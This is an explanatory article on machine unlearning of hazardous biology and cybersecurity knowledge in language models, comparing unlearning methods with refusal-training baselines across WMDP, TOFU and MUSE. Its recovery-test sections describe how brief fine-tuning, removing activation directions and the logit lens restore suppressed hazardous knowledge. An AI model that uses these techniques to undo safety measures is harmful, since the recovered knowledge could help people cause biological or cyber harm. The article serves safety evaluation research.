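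Łucki and colleagues built their questions from the abstracts in WMDP's biology papers, since abstracts are short and dense. They skipped entries of 1,000 characters or fewer to exclude those with only a title. GPT-4o mini then wrote about ten multiple-choice questions per paper, each with one correct option and three plausible wrong ones. The questions had to test concepts rather than reading comprehension, and make sense to someone who had not seen the paper. The team collected about 10,000 questions from each of four sources, the forget and retain sets for biology and for cybersecurity. They say the cybersecurity text, mostly scraped from GitHub, is often of doubtful quality, which is another reason to give the biology results more weight.

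### The recipe of Łucki and colleagues

The researchers then turned each question from the forget set into a preference pair, with one of 80 refusals as the preferred reply and the letter and text of the correct option as the rejected reply. GPT-4 wrote the refusals, and the researchers checked them by hand for variety. Some refusals cite rules ("Assisting with that is against my guidelines") and others cite inability ("That's beyond the scope of what I can do"). None is a plain "I don't know", so this is strictly a refusal baseline.

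For questions from the retain set, the researchers reversed the preference, so that the correct option was preferred and a refusal rejected. This serves much the same purpose as the AP loss, but DPO measures changes from the starting model, while AP compares the current probabilities of the answer and the refusal. At the start of training, DPO therefore raises the probability of retain-set answers and lowers that of refusals with its full starting weight, while AP has almost no effect until a refusal becomes nearly as likely as the answer.

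The training data mixed forget-set questions, retain-set questions and general conversations in a ratio of 50:25:25. The conversations came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of dialogues with an assistant, and were included to keep the model useful. The researchers put a random half of the examples into the format that chat software uses to mark turns in a conversation, because in their early experiments, training without this format had not changed the model's behaviour with it, or vice versa. They did the same for NPO. Researchers who train in one format and test in the other could therefore conclude that their baseline had failed, when the model had learned to refuse only in the training format.

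The recipe also makes the refusal-trained model's near-chance score on WMDP less surprising. Łucki and colleagues take the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused. Their DPO training had explicitly made the correct letter less likely on questions in the same four-option format, so the score could fall without the model losing any knowledge of biology.

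*Unlearners Can Lie* describes a different method, called IDK+AP. The researchers had Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP papers, with a target of about 10,000. They paired the questions with ten refusals and trained on the pairs for five passes. Despite the method's name, the sample refusals decline to discuss biological weapons rather than profess ignorance, so the question of whether a trained "I don't know" is true doesn't arise. The training never marks the correct option as a reply to avoid, which may be why accuracy on the WMDP biology questions hardly changed, whereas the accuracy of Łucki and colleagues' DPO model fell to near chance.

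### How much the choice of recipe matters

Fan, Wang and colleagues tested DPO, IDK+AP and ELM on WMDP with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4o to convert the forget set into questions and answers. In their overall ranking for forgetting and preserved abilities, DPO ranked highest of the three and IDK+AP ranked last of all twelve methods in the study. This is nearly the opposite of the TOFU results, where DPO wiped out the model's utility and IDK+AP preserved it.

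The difference probably comes from what each study counts as utility. TOFU's utility questions are about other invented authors, who closely resemble the ones to forget, so refusals that spread even slightly do a lot of damage. The utility tests on WMDP cover general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, which are further from the forget set. Fan, Wang and colleagues also drew their retain set from general Wikipedia text, where the AP loss may have helped less than it does with questions from a neighbouring subject.

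They suspect that the main cause is the IDK part of the loss, which trains the model to give a particular reply, while DPO only trains it to make the refusal more likely relative to the true answer. To test this, they trained with DPO for a few passes and then switched to IDK+AP. This model kept more of its utility than one trained with IDK+AP alone, and forgetting remained effective.

A warm start could help by lowering the initial IDK loss. If a refusal's log-probability is −25, the IDK loss on that example is 25, and training has to change the model a great deal to reduce it. If DPO has already raised the log-probability to −5, the loss starts at 5. These numbers are invented, but the lower starting loss fits Fan, Wang and colleagues' explanation that DPO makes the transition to refusing smoother. Developers usually use the opposite order, with ordinary fine-tuning before DPO. The finding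 comes from a single pair of methods, and the researchers present it as evidence about the mechanism, not as a general recommendation.

Costs vary as well. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports these figures for training on two A6000 graphics processors:

| Method | Training time | Average memory |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 4.0 minutes | 36.8 GB |
| SimNPO | 25.5 minutes | 91.9 GB |
| IDK+AP | 210.7 minutes | 50.0 GB |

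IDK+AP took about 52 times as long as RMU, and writing the questions takes additional time. Refusal training is a simpler idea than unlearning, but it isn't necessarily faster. Three and a half hours is still a short time for a research group, so training time is a weak reason to leave the baseline out. An appendix to the paper mentions eight processors for the unlearning runs, not two, so the exact times are less certain than the size of the gap.

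Much of the gap probably reflects how long the researchers chose to train. IDK+AP was trained for five passes through thousands of questions, whereas Fan, Wang and colleagues trained every method for 125 steps of four examples each. A refusal baseline trained that briefly should also take minutes. But if the model has barely learned to refuse, the baseline is weak, and almost any unlearning method will look good in comparison.

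## Do the usual benchmark scores tell unlearning from refusal?

Some benchmarks score the text a model writes, while others use the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A refusal completely changes the text, but the relative probabilities of the answers may barely change. The same refusal-trained model can therefore look ignorant on one benchmark and almost unchanged on another.

### Two ways to score a WMDP question

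One way to score a WMDP question is to let the model write a reply and check whether it gives the correct option, from A to D. The more common way is letter scoring, which Łucki and colleagues used. It ignores the reply and counts the most probable of the four letters as the answer. Zare Zade and colleagues still scored WMDP by option probability in 2026.

Suppose the correct option is B. These invented probabilities for the next token show how the two ways can disagree:

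| Next token | Original model | Trained to refuse | Trained to refuse and to avoid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| B (correct) | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| "I", the start of a refusal | 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Anything else | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If the software always picks the most probable token, both refusal-trained models begin with "I" and then decline to answer, so someone reading their replies would give neither any credit. Letter scoring compares only the four letters, which together have 8% of the probability in each model, and gives credit if the correct letter, B, ranks first. The model that only learned to refuse still ranks B first, so it gets the same credit as the original. The model that also learned to avoid B ranks A first and gets none. Their probabilities for B differ by 3.5 percentage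 points, though neither model would normally write that letter.

The same difference in training probably explains why, of the two WMDP refusal baselines in the last section, only Łucki and colleagues' DPO model fell to near chance. Letter scoring can therefore detect knowledge behind a refusal only if the training hasn't changed how the model ranks the answer letters.

Low scores are ambiguous under both methods. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that ranks A first on every question scores about 25% by letter, whatever knowledge it has. A model that refuses every question scores 0% on its written replies, while a model without the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing.

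### Free answers from twelve methods

Fan, Wang and colleagues applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared each resulting model's multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions with its free answers. They used a second language model, trained to compare sentences, to judge whether each free answer implied the correct answer, contradicted it or did neither. The entailment score is the share of replies that imply the correct answer, so a lower score means less of the knowledge appears in the replies.

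The researchers put two sample answers before each question to show how short a reply should be. Otherwise, a model could score low because of its formatting. They also repeated the scoring with a larger comparison model and with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the broad pattern stayed the same. These are the results for the original model and the methods covered here:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Entailment score | With GPT-4o mini as judge |
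|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.31 |

NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple choice, with accuracies of 28% and 27%. In free answers, RMU's model gave the correct answer in 16% of its replies and NPO's in 2%. If this entailment score measured only forgetting, NPO would be clearly better.

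But part of NPO's low score comes from broken text. A string of "@nate", like the one the NPO model produced on the question about virus genomes, implies nothing, so it counts as a forgotten answer. The researchers also compared NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where the two versions had similar MMLU scores, 72% for NPO and 76% for RMU. On GSM8K, which requires written solutions to school maths problems, the RMU version scored 90% and the NPO version 0%. A model that can no longer write out solutions to maths problems is unlikely to write out an answer about virology, whether or not it still has the knowledge.

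A refusal scores the same as gibberish because neither implies the correct answer. A model that knew everything and always refused would have an entailment score of zero. The score also lacks a good baseline for ignorance. The example question that Fan, Wang and colleagues publish includes the four options. If every question does, a model that guessed and wrote out one of the options would score about 0.25. DPO scores close to that, at 0.24, but most of the unlearned models score well below it. Scores that low suggest that the models fail to give usable answers, more than that they lack the facts.

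The paper's text says that DPO had the best free-answer result of the three refusal methods, but in its table IDK+AP scored 0.07 and DPO 0.24, where lower is better. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals (0.06 to 0.09 and 0.22 to 0.27) don't overlap, and all three judges put IDK+AP ahead. The table should take precedence. DPO does lead the refusal methods in the paper's overall ranking, so the mistake may come from confusing the two results.

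As a group, the refusal methods left multiple-choice accuracy higher than the other methods did. Fan, Wang and colleagues see this as one of the main reasons why few researchers use refusal for unlearning. But the result is useful for a baseline, because a model that often picks the right option but rarely gives it in a written answer probably still has the knowledge. Comparing multiple-choice and written-answer scores can therefore reveal suppression that neither score would show alone. The comparison fails with a model like Łucki and colleagues' DPO baseline, which scores near chance on multiple choice and also refuses to give written answers.

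### The truth ratio

Maini and colleagues designed one of TOFU's scores to catch models that no longer repeat a memorised answer but still favour it over false ones. For each question, they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers in the same style. For a question about which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one false answer replaces the genre with "Romance".

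If ỹ is the paraphrase and w stands for a false answer, the truth ratio is

R = [average over the false answers of p(w|x)^(1/|w|)] / p(ỹ|x)^(1/|ỹ|)

The exponents adjust for length, so each term is a typical probability per token. The paraphrase replaces the original answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence used in training. Suppose a model gives the paraphrase 0.60 per token and the false answers 0.15 on average. Then R is 0.25, because the model gives the true answer a much higher probability. A model with no knowledge of the author should give "Romance" and "Historical Fiction" similar probabilities, which puts R closer to 1.

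The truth ratio can reveal a preference for the truth even in a model that always refuses, because the effect of refusal can cancel out. The paraphrase and the false answers usually begin with the same words, here the author's name. Suppose refusal training makes the model a hundred times less likely to begin that way and changes nothing else. If the answers are ten tokens long, this multiplies each typical probability by 0.01^(1/10), or about 0.63. The paraphrase drops from 0.60 to 0.38 and the false answers from 0.15 to 0.095, but R is still 0.25.

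Truth ratios from different papers may not be comparable, because not all papers average the false answers in the same way. *Replay What Matters* (2026) replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. Suppose one false answer gets 0.40, the other four get 0.01 each and the paraphrase gets 0.10. The ordinary average gives a ratio of 0.88, close to ignorance, while the geometric mean gives 0.21, a clear preference for the truth.

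### Forget quality

Forget quality compares the truth ratios of an unlearned model with those of the retain model, which never saw the forgotten authors. The first step is to compute R for every forget-set question in both models. For any value r, let F_U(r) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most r, and F_R(r) the same share for the retain model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, uses the largest gap between these curves:

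D = maximum over r of |F_U(r) − F_R(r)|

It then converts D into a p-value, roughly the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When both models answer the same number of questions, n, the formula in Maini and colleagues' appendix simplifies to

p ≈ 2 · exp(−n·D²)

Some later papers report the base-10 logarithm of this p-value as the forget quality, so that the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes about −1.3.

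Maini and colleagues checked that the test gives sensible results. It couldn't readily distinguish retain models trained on different shares of the invented authors when the questions covered authors that none of the models had been trained on, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. Comparing a retain model with one trained on everything gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The test also couldn't distinguish retain models from the original Llama-2-7B, which hadn't been trained on any of the invented authors.

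The formula makes the test much stricter for large forget sets. Suppose D is 0.2. With two authors to forget, there are 40 questions, so the p-value is about 0.40 and the model passes easily. With 20 authors, there are 400 questions, and the same D gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. A method that passes with two authors and fails with 20 may have been equally close to the retain model both times.

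Two kinds of failure can also pass the test. Maini and colleagues point out that a model producing gibberish may give true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can match the retain model's. They rely on model utility to catch such cases. The test also compares whole distributions rather than matching individual questions, so an unlearned model could still give true answers much higher probability than false ones on some questions where the retain model doesn't, as long as the opposite happens on others.

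### How refusal baselines scored on TOFU

The TOFU paper calls IDK fine-tuning "preference optimization". Maini and colleagues compared it with gradient ascent, gradient difference and a variant that keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. When Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, none of the four methods achieved a forget quality above 0.01. With ten authors, some models reached a high forget quality but lost much of their utility. In the IDK and gradient difference models, utility first collapsed while forget quality rose, then recovered while forget quality fell again. Neither refusal nor unlearning worked, so these results don't distinguish the two.

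Zhang and colleagues got a different result with NPO. They trained each method for ten passes instead of five and reported the pass with the highest forget quality, averaged over five runs. When the model had to forget two authors, several methods passed the 0.05 threshold, but only versions of NPO passed with ten. With twenty, gradient ascent, IDK and DPO all failed, even with an added retain loss.

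Forget quality therefore distinguishes NPO from the refusal baselines, perhaps because refusals cancel out of the truth ratio. But gradient ascent also scores low, so a low score doesn't specifically indicate refusal. A high score shows only that the model gives these answers relative probabilities similar to those from a model that never learned the material. NPO has an advantage on this test because it trains directly on the probabilities of the forget set's true answers, and the test is built from such probabilities.

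Zare Zade and colleagues evaluate TOFU with a different score, forget efficacy, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the harmonic mean of five measurements on the forget set: how much the reply overlaps with the true answer, whether it implies the true answer, how varied its words are, how probable the true answer is, and the truth ratio. These are their results for Llama-2-7B after forgetting 20 authors. NPO, DPO and IDK include an ordinary retain loss:

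| Method | Model utility | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Gradient difference | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| IDK | 5.3 | 58.8 |
| IDK+AP | 74.2 | 61.3 |

DPO scores slightly higher than NPO on forgetting, although forget quality ranked NPO higher, but DPO leaves the model with no utility. IDK+AP forgets less than NPO and preserves far more utility. On a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, NPO with a different retain loss scored lower than IDK+AP on both utility (65.5 against 72.7) and forget efficacy (57.5 against 65.8). By these numbers, a refusal baseline can compete with an unlearning method.

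Forget efficacy is a poor measure of ignorance, though. Three of its five parts depend only on the written reply, and a short, varied refusal scores almost perfectly on all three. The truth ratio part is worse, because it equals 1 minus the smaller of R and 1/R and so gives higher scores to truth ratios (R) far from 1. Yet Zare Zade and colleagues write that a model without the knowledge should give correct and incorrect answers similar probabilities, which would put R near 1. If R were exactly 1 throughout, a perfectly ignorant model would score zero on this part and therefore on the harmonic mean, which is the worst possible score.

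The separate measurements are more informative than the total because the IDK model forgot more than the NPO model when measured by its replies, but far less when measured by its probabilities. With two authors to forget, the IDK model never gave a reply that implied the true answer, but its average probability per token for the true answer was still 71.6%. The NPO model's average was only 10.3%, yet its replies to 12 of the 40 questions (30%) implied the true answer.

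The same split appears with knowledge from pretraining. Zare Zade and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget a small group of real people, then measured both quantities:

| Forgetting real people | Replies that imply the true answer | Probability per token of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| IDK | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| IDK+AP | 1.5% | 22.6% |
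| NPO | 4.8% | 5.9% |

All four methods nearly eliminated correct replies. But the true answer kept 55% to 81% of its original per-token probability under the refusal methods, and 15% under NPO. This probability therefore distinguishes refusal from NPO much better than the replies do. It is less useful for showing that NPO removed the knowledge, because NPO directly trains the model to lower it.

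Maini and colleagues had warned of a similar problem when they explained why TOFU needs several measurements. They described an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model starts to answer incorrectly but still assigns the true answer as much probability as before. They had also seen replies to questions about real authors get worse while the probability of the correct answer held steady.

### Prompts and filters, which leave the weights alone

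Refusal training might in principle remove some knowledge by accident, so a good score for a refusal baseline doesn't prove that the benchmark fails to distinguish refusal from unlearning. Safeguards that leave the model's weights unchanged avoid this problem because they can't remove knowledge. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested two such safeguards, a fixed instruction added to each question and a filter that checks questions or answers.

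On WMDP, their instruction told the model to answer incorrectly if a question could help someone make a weapon. Their filter was a second model, Llama-2-7B, which judged whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If it wouldn't, the software told the main model to give a random wrong answer. An extra check let questions on unrelated subjects through. The table compares these safeguards with RMU and SSD, one of the older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues had tested on Zephyr-7B:

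| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Instruction | 48.7% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 56.6% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |

Thaker and colleagues call the results of such safeguards comparable to those of fine-tuning. This is true of SSD but not of RMU. In biology, the filter lowered accuracy about half as much as RMU did, but it also did less damage to neighbouring knowledge, scoring 48.2% on ordinary virology questions against 25.9% for RMU.

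Still, the instruction lowered the model's biology score by 15 points without changing any weights. To follow it, the model has to avoid the right answer, which it can do reliably only if it can identify that answer. A score can therefore fall this much without any loss of knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that a fall as large as RMU's could happen in the same way, since neither safeguard brought scores near chance. Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model scored near chance, but its weights had changed.

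On TOFU, instructing the model to forget the authors did not change its replies. Output filters did much better. The simplest one searched for the names of the forgotten authors. It blocked every answer about them when there were two, 94% when there were ten and 92% when there were twenty, and let through all the correct answers about the other authors. It works well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. Llama-2-7B was a poor filter by comparison. With ten authors to forget, it blocked so many harmless answers that the system answered only 9.9% of the retain questions correctly.

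The name filter also breaks the truth ratio. It gives zero probability to any answer containing a forgotten author's name, and most of the paraphrased correct answers contain the name, so computing the ratio usually means dividing by zero. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their filters wouldn't pass TOFU's statistical test without more engineering. They argue that this matters little when users can reach a model only through a company's servers and have no retain model to compare it with.

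Thaker and colleagues' experiments show that benchmark scores alone can't establish an advantage for unlearning over filtering. They don't show that a filter protects as well as unlearning would, because they assume curious users who ask ordinary questions and don't attempt jailbreaks. Thaker and colleagues call for metrics that can separate the two approaches, and suggest measuring properties of the weights directly.

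### Asking for the same knowledge in another form

If training has removed a fact, changing the form of the question shouldn't bring it back. MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, allows a simple check. One test gives the model the beginning of a passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. Another asks questions about the same passages. Zare Zade and colleagues ran both on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned the books through fine-tuning. The unlearned models in this table had a retain loss that kept their predictions close to the original model's:

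| Overlap with the correct text, books | Continuing a passage | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 54.4 | 36.7 |
| SimNPO | 13.1 | 46.9 |
| Trained without the forgotten books | 14.4 | 30.3 |

When asked to continue the text, the model trained with SimNPO reproduced it about as poorly as a model that had never seen it. By that measure unlearning succeeded, but the model still answered questions about the books as well as before. With the ordinary retain loss, SimNPO left a model that reproduced more of the text (25.8) and answered fewer questions correctly (36.7), so the result depends on the training setup. The experiment had no refusal baseline, but Zare Zade and colleagues cite earlier findings that refusal-style unlearning often works for questions and answers and fails when the model continues a text.

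Scores also depend on the wording of the expected answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that TOFU's forget quality changes considerably when the tester replaces the original answers with paraphrases. Training can make one sentence improbable without affecting another that has the same meaning, so an unlearned model can resemble the retain model on only one version.

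A change of format can also lower a score when no knowledge is missing. Thaker and colleagues instructed Llama-2-7B to behave as though it had never heard of Harry Potter. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated commonsense benchmark, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, although its weights had not changed. A rephrased question that restores an answer is therefore good evidence that the knowledge survived, but a failure to restore it is much weaker evidence of removal, because the new wording may itself have caused the wrong answer.

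## How do unlearned and refusal-trained models compare under the same recovery tests?

Benchmark scores don't show whether the knowledge is gone, so researchers use recovery tests. Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on unlearned models and a refusal baseline, in a study they released in September 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They trained two versions of Zephyr-7B, one with NPO and the other, the refusal baseline, with DPO, and compared them with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released.

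They scored every model by its answer letters on WMDP's biology questions and assumed full access to each model, including its weights and activations. Li and colleagues had not claimed that RMU could withstand this much access, but such access is appropriate for testing whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

These are the accuracies from their three most informative tests:

| WMDP biology accuracy | Original model | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
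|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery test | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After brief fine-tuning | – | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After removing activation directions | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Read from an intermediate layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

### Gap recovered

The three altered models start from slightly different scores, so it helps to express each result as a share of what training had taken away. Gap recovered is

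G = (accuracy in the recovery test − accuracy after training) / (original accuracy − accuracy after training)

where "training" means unlearning or refusal training. RMU lowered accuracy by 34.5 points, from 64.4% to 29.9%, and brief fine-tuning raised it by 32.5 points, so the gap recovered is 32.5 / 34.5, or 94%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Gap recovered | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
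|---|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Direction removal | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Intermediate layer | 6% | 26% | 56% |

A value above 100% means the model scored higher than the original. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of each figure is roughly four percentage points. This does not include variation between training runs, because the study has only one final model per method.

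The ranking of the models depends on the test. The refusal baseline is clearly the easiest to restore only when the answer comes from an intermediate layer, and RMU is the easiest on the other two tests. Two further tests added computer-generated text to the questions or deleted a small share of the weights. RMU recovered the most in both (70% each time), and NPO recovered the least (47% and 31%, respectively).

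### Brief fine-tuning

The fine-tuning results in the table come from training on five examples from the forget set. After this training, the RMU model answered about 410 more questions correctly. Five examples can't contain the answers to that many questions, so nearly all of the knowledge behind the new correct answers must have survived unlearning.

Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on the retain set, which covers general biology and by design excludes the hazardous material. Ten examples raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO, recovering 92%, 80% and 66% of the lost accuracy. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models returned to their original accuracy.

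The result with 1,000 examples matters most for NPO. After five forget-set examples, half of its lost accuracy was still missing, possibly because the knowledge had been removed. If general biology questions restore that accuracy, the knowledge was probably still there. However, the researchers did not fine-tune the original model on the same 1,000 examples, so we can't tell how much its score would have risen anyway, from practice with the question format or from learning some relevant biology. These effects could account for a few points of NPO's recovery.

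The recovery test also differed slightly between models. The RMU model trained on running text, while the NPO and DPO models trained on multiple-choice questions, as they had during unlearning and refusal training. Training on multiple-choice questions should, if anything, improve scores on a multiple-choice benchmark, so this difference probably doesn't explain why the RMU model recovered the most.

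### Removing directions from the activations

The second test changes the model's activations but not its weights. Łucki and colleagues calculated the average difference between the original and altered models' activations at each layer on forget-set questions. This difference is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the numbers in an activation vector. They then removed that direction from the altered model's activations while it answered the benchmark questions.

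RMU's model scored 64.7%, slightly above the original, so it regained all the accuracy that RMU had removed. This is the study's clearest result because nothing was added to the weights, and the same few patterns applied to every question, so they could not have supplied individual answers. The regained accuracy came from knowledge still in the weights.

Most of RMU's effect comes from a small part of the model. Removing the directions only in the three layers that RMU had trained restored all the lost accuracy, and removing one in a single layer recovered 78% of it. With NPO and DPO, removing a direction in a single layer never brought accuracy above about 38%, so these methods seem to spread their changes across the model.

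The main version of this test needs the original model for comparison, so Łucki and colleagues also tried a version that used only the altered model, comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. The better of two attempts reached 54.6% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO, or 72%, 57% and 77% of the gap. DPO, the refusal baseline, recovered slightly more than RMU in this version but far less in the main one, so the ranking of the methods can depend on which version of the test is used.

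### The logit lens

A language model normally computes logits only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer's activations, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. Łucki and colleagues did this at every layer, ranked the four answer letters by their logits and reported the layer with the highest accuracy. In the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers become readable at layer 19 of 32.

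This test can detect when the right answer appears in a model's middle layers but later layers suppress it. This seems to happen to some extent in the refusal baseline, whose best layer scored 48.2%, about 20 points above its normal output. The gain was nine points for NPO and two for RMU. RMU's gain is little more than noise, particularly because picking the best of many layers raises the score.

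Łucki and colleagues conclude that the unlearning methods remove knowledge from the activations more effectively than refusal training does. That fairly describes the activations, but not the weights. RMU scrambles activations in the early layers, which leaves the logit lens nothing to read in the later ones. The same RMU model recovered 6% of the gap on the logit lens test and 101% when the researchers removed the scrambling. Someone who had used only the logit lens would have wrongly ranked RMU as the best of the three at removing knowledge.

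The paper gives two accuracies for the refusal baseline on this test, 56% in the text and 48.2% in the results table, and doesn't explain the difference. Formatting doesn't account for it, since the baseline scored 50.7% when the questions were in chat format. The most likely cause is a mix-up, because the baseline recovered 56% of the gap on this test and had 56.1% accuracy in one of the direction-removal experiments. The table is the safer source, but the baseline has the highest score of the three altered models with either figure.

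### Could damage explain the low recoveries?

A model may fail to recover knowledge because the knowledge is gone, or because training has damaged its ability to use what it knows. MMLU gives a rough measure of this damage. The original model scored 58.1%, compared with 57.1% after RMU, 52.1% after NPO and 49.7% after DPO. The NPO and DPO models, which recovered less than the RMU model in fine-tuning and direction removal, also lost more on MMLU.

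To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that damage reduces a model's accuracy above chance by the same proportion on both benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the NPO model scored 53.3% on MMLU, which is 28.3 points above chance, compared with 33.1 for the original model, so it kept about 85% of its general ability. On the biology questions, the original model scored 39.4 points above chance. About 85% of that is 33.7 points, so the NPO model could be expected to reach only about 58.7% even with all its knowledge intact. Using 58.7% instead of 64.4% in the formula raises its gap recovered from 51% to 61%.

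| Gap recovered | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, as measured | 94% | 51% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning, adjusted for damage | 95% | 61% | 104% |
| Direction removal, as measured | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Direction removal, adjusted for damage | 104% | 78% | 99% |

The adjustment removes most of the differences in the direction-removal test. One reason is that the test itself lowered MMLU, from 52.1% to 45.6% for NPO and from 49.7% to 46.7% for DPO. Neither model could be expected to return to 64.4% after that drop, and the refusal baseline recovered about as much as its general ability allowed.

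NPO's lower recovery in fine-tuning is harder to attribute to damage. The refusal baseline lost more on MMLU than NPO did, yet regained much more of its biology score. Damage therefore can't explain the whole difference, unless NPO did damage that MMLU doesn't detect. That is possible, since other NPO models have kept reasonable multiple-choice scores while losing the ability to write coherent text. The calculation is also crude, because part of the MMLU loss comes from neighbouring subjects such as virology, and damage may not be proportional across benchmarks.

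### How stable is the order?

When Łucki and colleagues repeated the tests with the questions in chat format, fine-tuning on five examples recovered 92% of the gap for DPO, 90% for RMU and 49% for NPO, so RMU's lead over the refusal baseline disappeared. The logit lens results were much the same as before, with 62% recovered for DPO, 7% for NPO and nothing for RMU.

The same tests on cybersecurity used separately trained models. The original model scored only 42.6%, and NPO and DPO each lowered this by less than ten points, so a one-point error in accuracy shifts the share of the gap recovered by about ten percentage points for these two methods. Fine-tuning recovered 94% of the gap for RMU, 74% for NPO and 71% for DPO, so NPO resisted fine-tuning no better than refusal training did. The logit lens recovered 63% for DPO, 15% for RMU and nothing for NPO.

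The refusal baseline is weak under the logit lens in both biology and cybersecurity, and in both formats. NPO's advantage under fine-tuning appears in both formats in biology but not in cybersecurity, where the data are noisier.

It is also unclear whether that advantage comes from NPO's loss function. Besides using the larger learning rate, NPO made three passes through the training data, while DPO made two. The study tested one base model and one refusal recipe, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of these settings. A refusal baseline trained with NPO's settings might have been harder to restore, although it might also have lost even more on MMLU.

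### Is unlearning "not different from safety training"?

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training". They give four similarities: both depend on particular directions in the activations, both rely on a small set of critical weights, fine-tuning on unrelated data quickly undoes both, and added text can defeat both.

There is strong evidence that all three models kept much of the knowledge that their normal scores suggested they had lost. Each regained at least ten points on several tests that could not have taught it the answers. The researchers consider an unlearning method to have failed if even one test recovers the knowledge, and all three models fail by that standard. This conclusion is a little generous to RMU, the leading unlearning method for hazardous knowledge at the time, because it recovered more than the refusal baseline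 on four of the five tests in the main results.

But the three methods were not equally easy to reverse. NPO recovered less than the refusal baseline on all five tests in the main results. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" and that gradient ascent might be a promising way to remove knowledge from the weights. That seems to conflict with the statement that unlearning is no different. Their result with 1,000 retain-set examples helps to reconcile the two, because it suggests that NPO made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. This is a real advantage over refusal, but a little more fine-tuning overcomes it.

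The four similarities also don't show that unlearning and refusal training work in the same way. Both are short rounds of fine-tuning on a model that already has the knowledge, and perhaps any such change is easy to reverse, whatever it does inside the model. The different logit lens results suggest that RMU and refusal training do different things, even though neither removes the knowledge.

A model can also recover its score without recovering the capability. Some of the added texts made RMU's model write fluent answers that were often wrong, and the texts that restored the most accuracy did not necessarily make it coherent. Gap recovered measures whether a model can again choose the correct multiple-choice answer, which is good evidence that information survived but weaker evidence of how useful the model would be to an attacker.

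### Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning

Fan, Wang and colleagues also tested how well their twelve altered versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct withstood recovery attempts. They argue that robustness studies had usually tested one of two kinds of fine-tuning, and that the two should be kept apart. Relearning trains the altered model on text from the forget set, while unrelated fine-tuning trains it on other tasks, here solving school maths problems, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

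Relearning restored more of the forgotten knowledge than fine-tuning on unrelated maths problems did, with about a twentieth as many examples. But relearning is not strictly a recovery test, because hundreds of texts from the forget set can teach a model some of the material again. Maths problems contain no virology, so fine-tuning on them gives clearer evidence of what was still in the weights.

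The most robust methods differed between relearning and unrelated fine-tuning. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally withstood relearning better than RMU, DPO and ELM did. Łucki and colleagues also found low recovery for NPO. The order could reverse under unrelated fine-tuning, where RMU held up better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. DPO was the most robust of the three refusal methods under unrelated fine-tuning, but not consistently under relearning.

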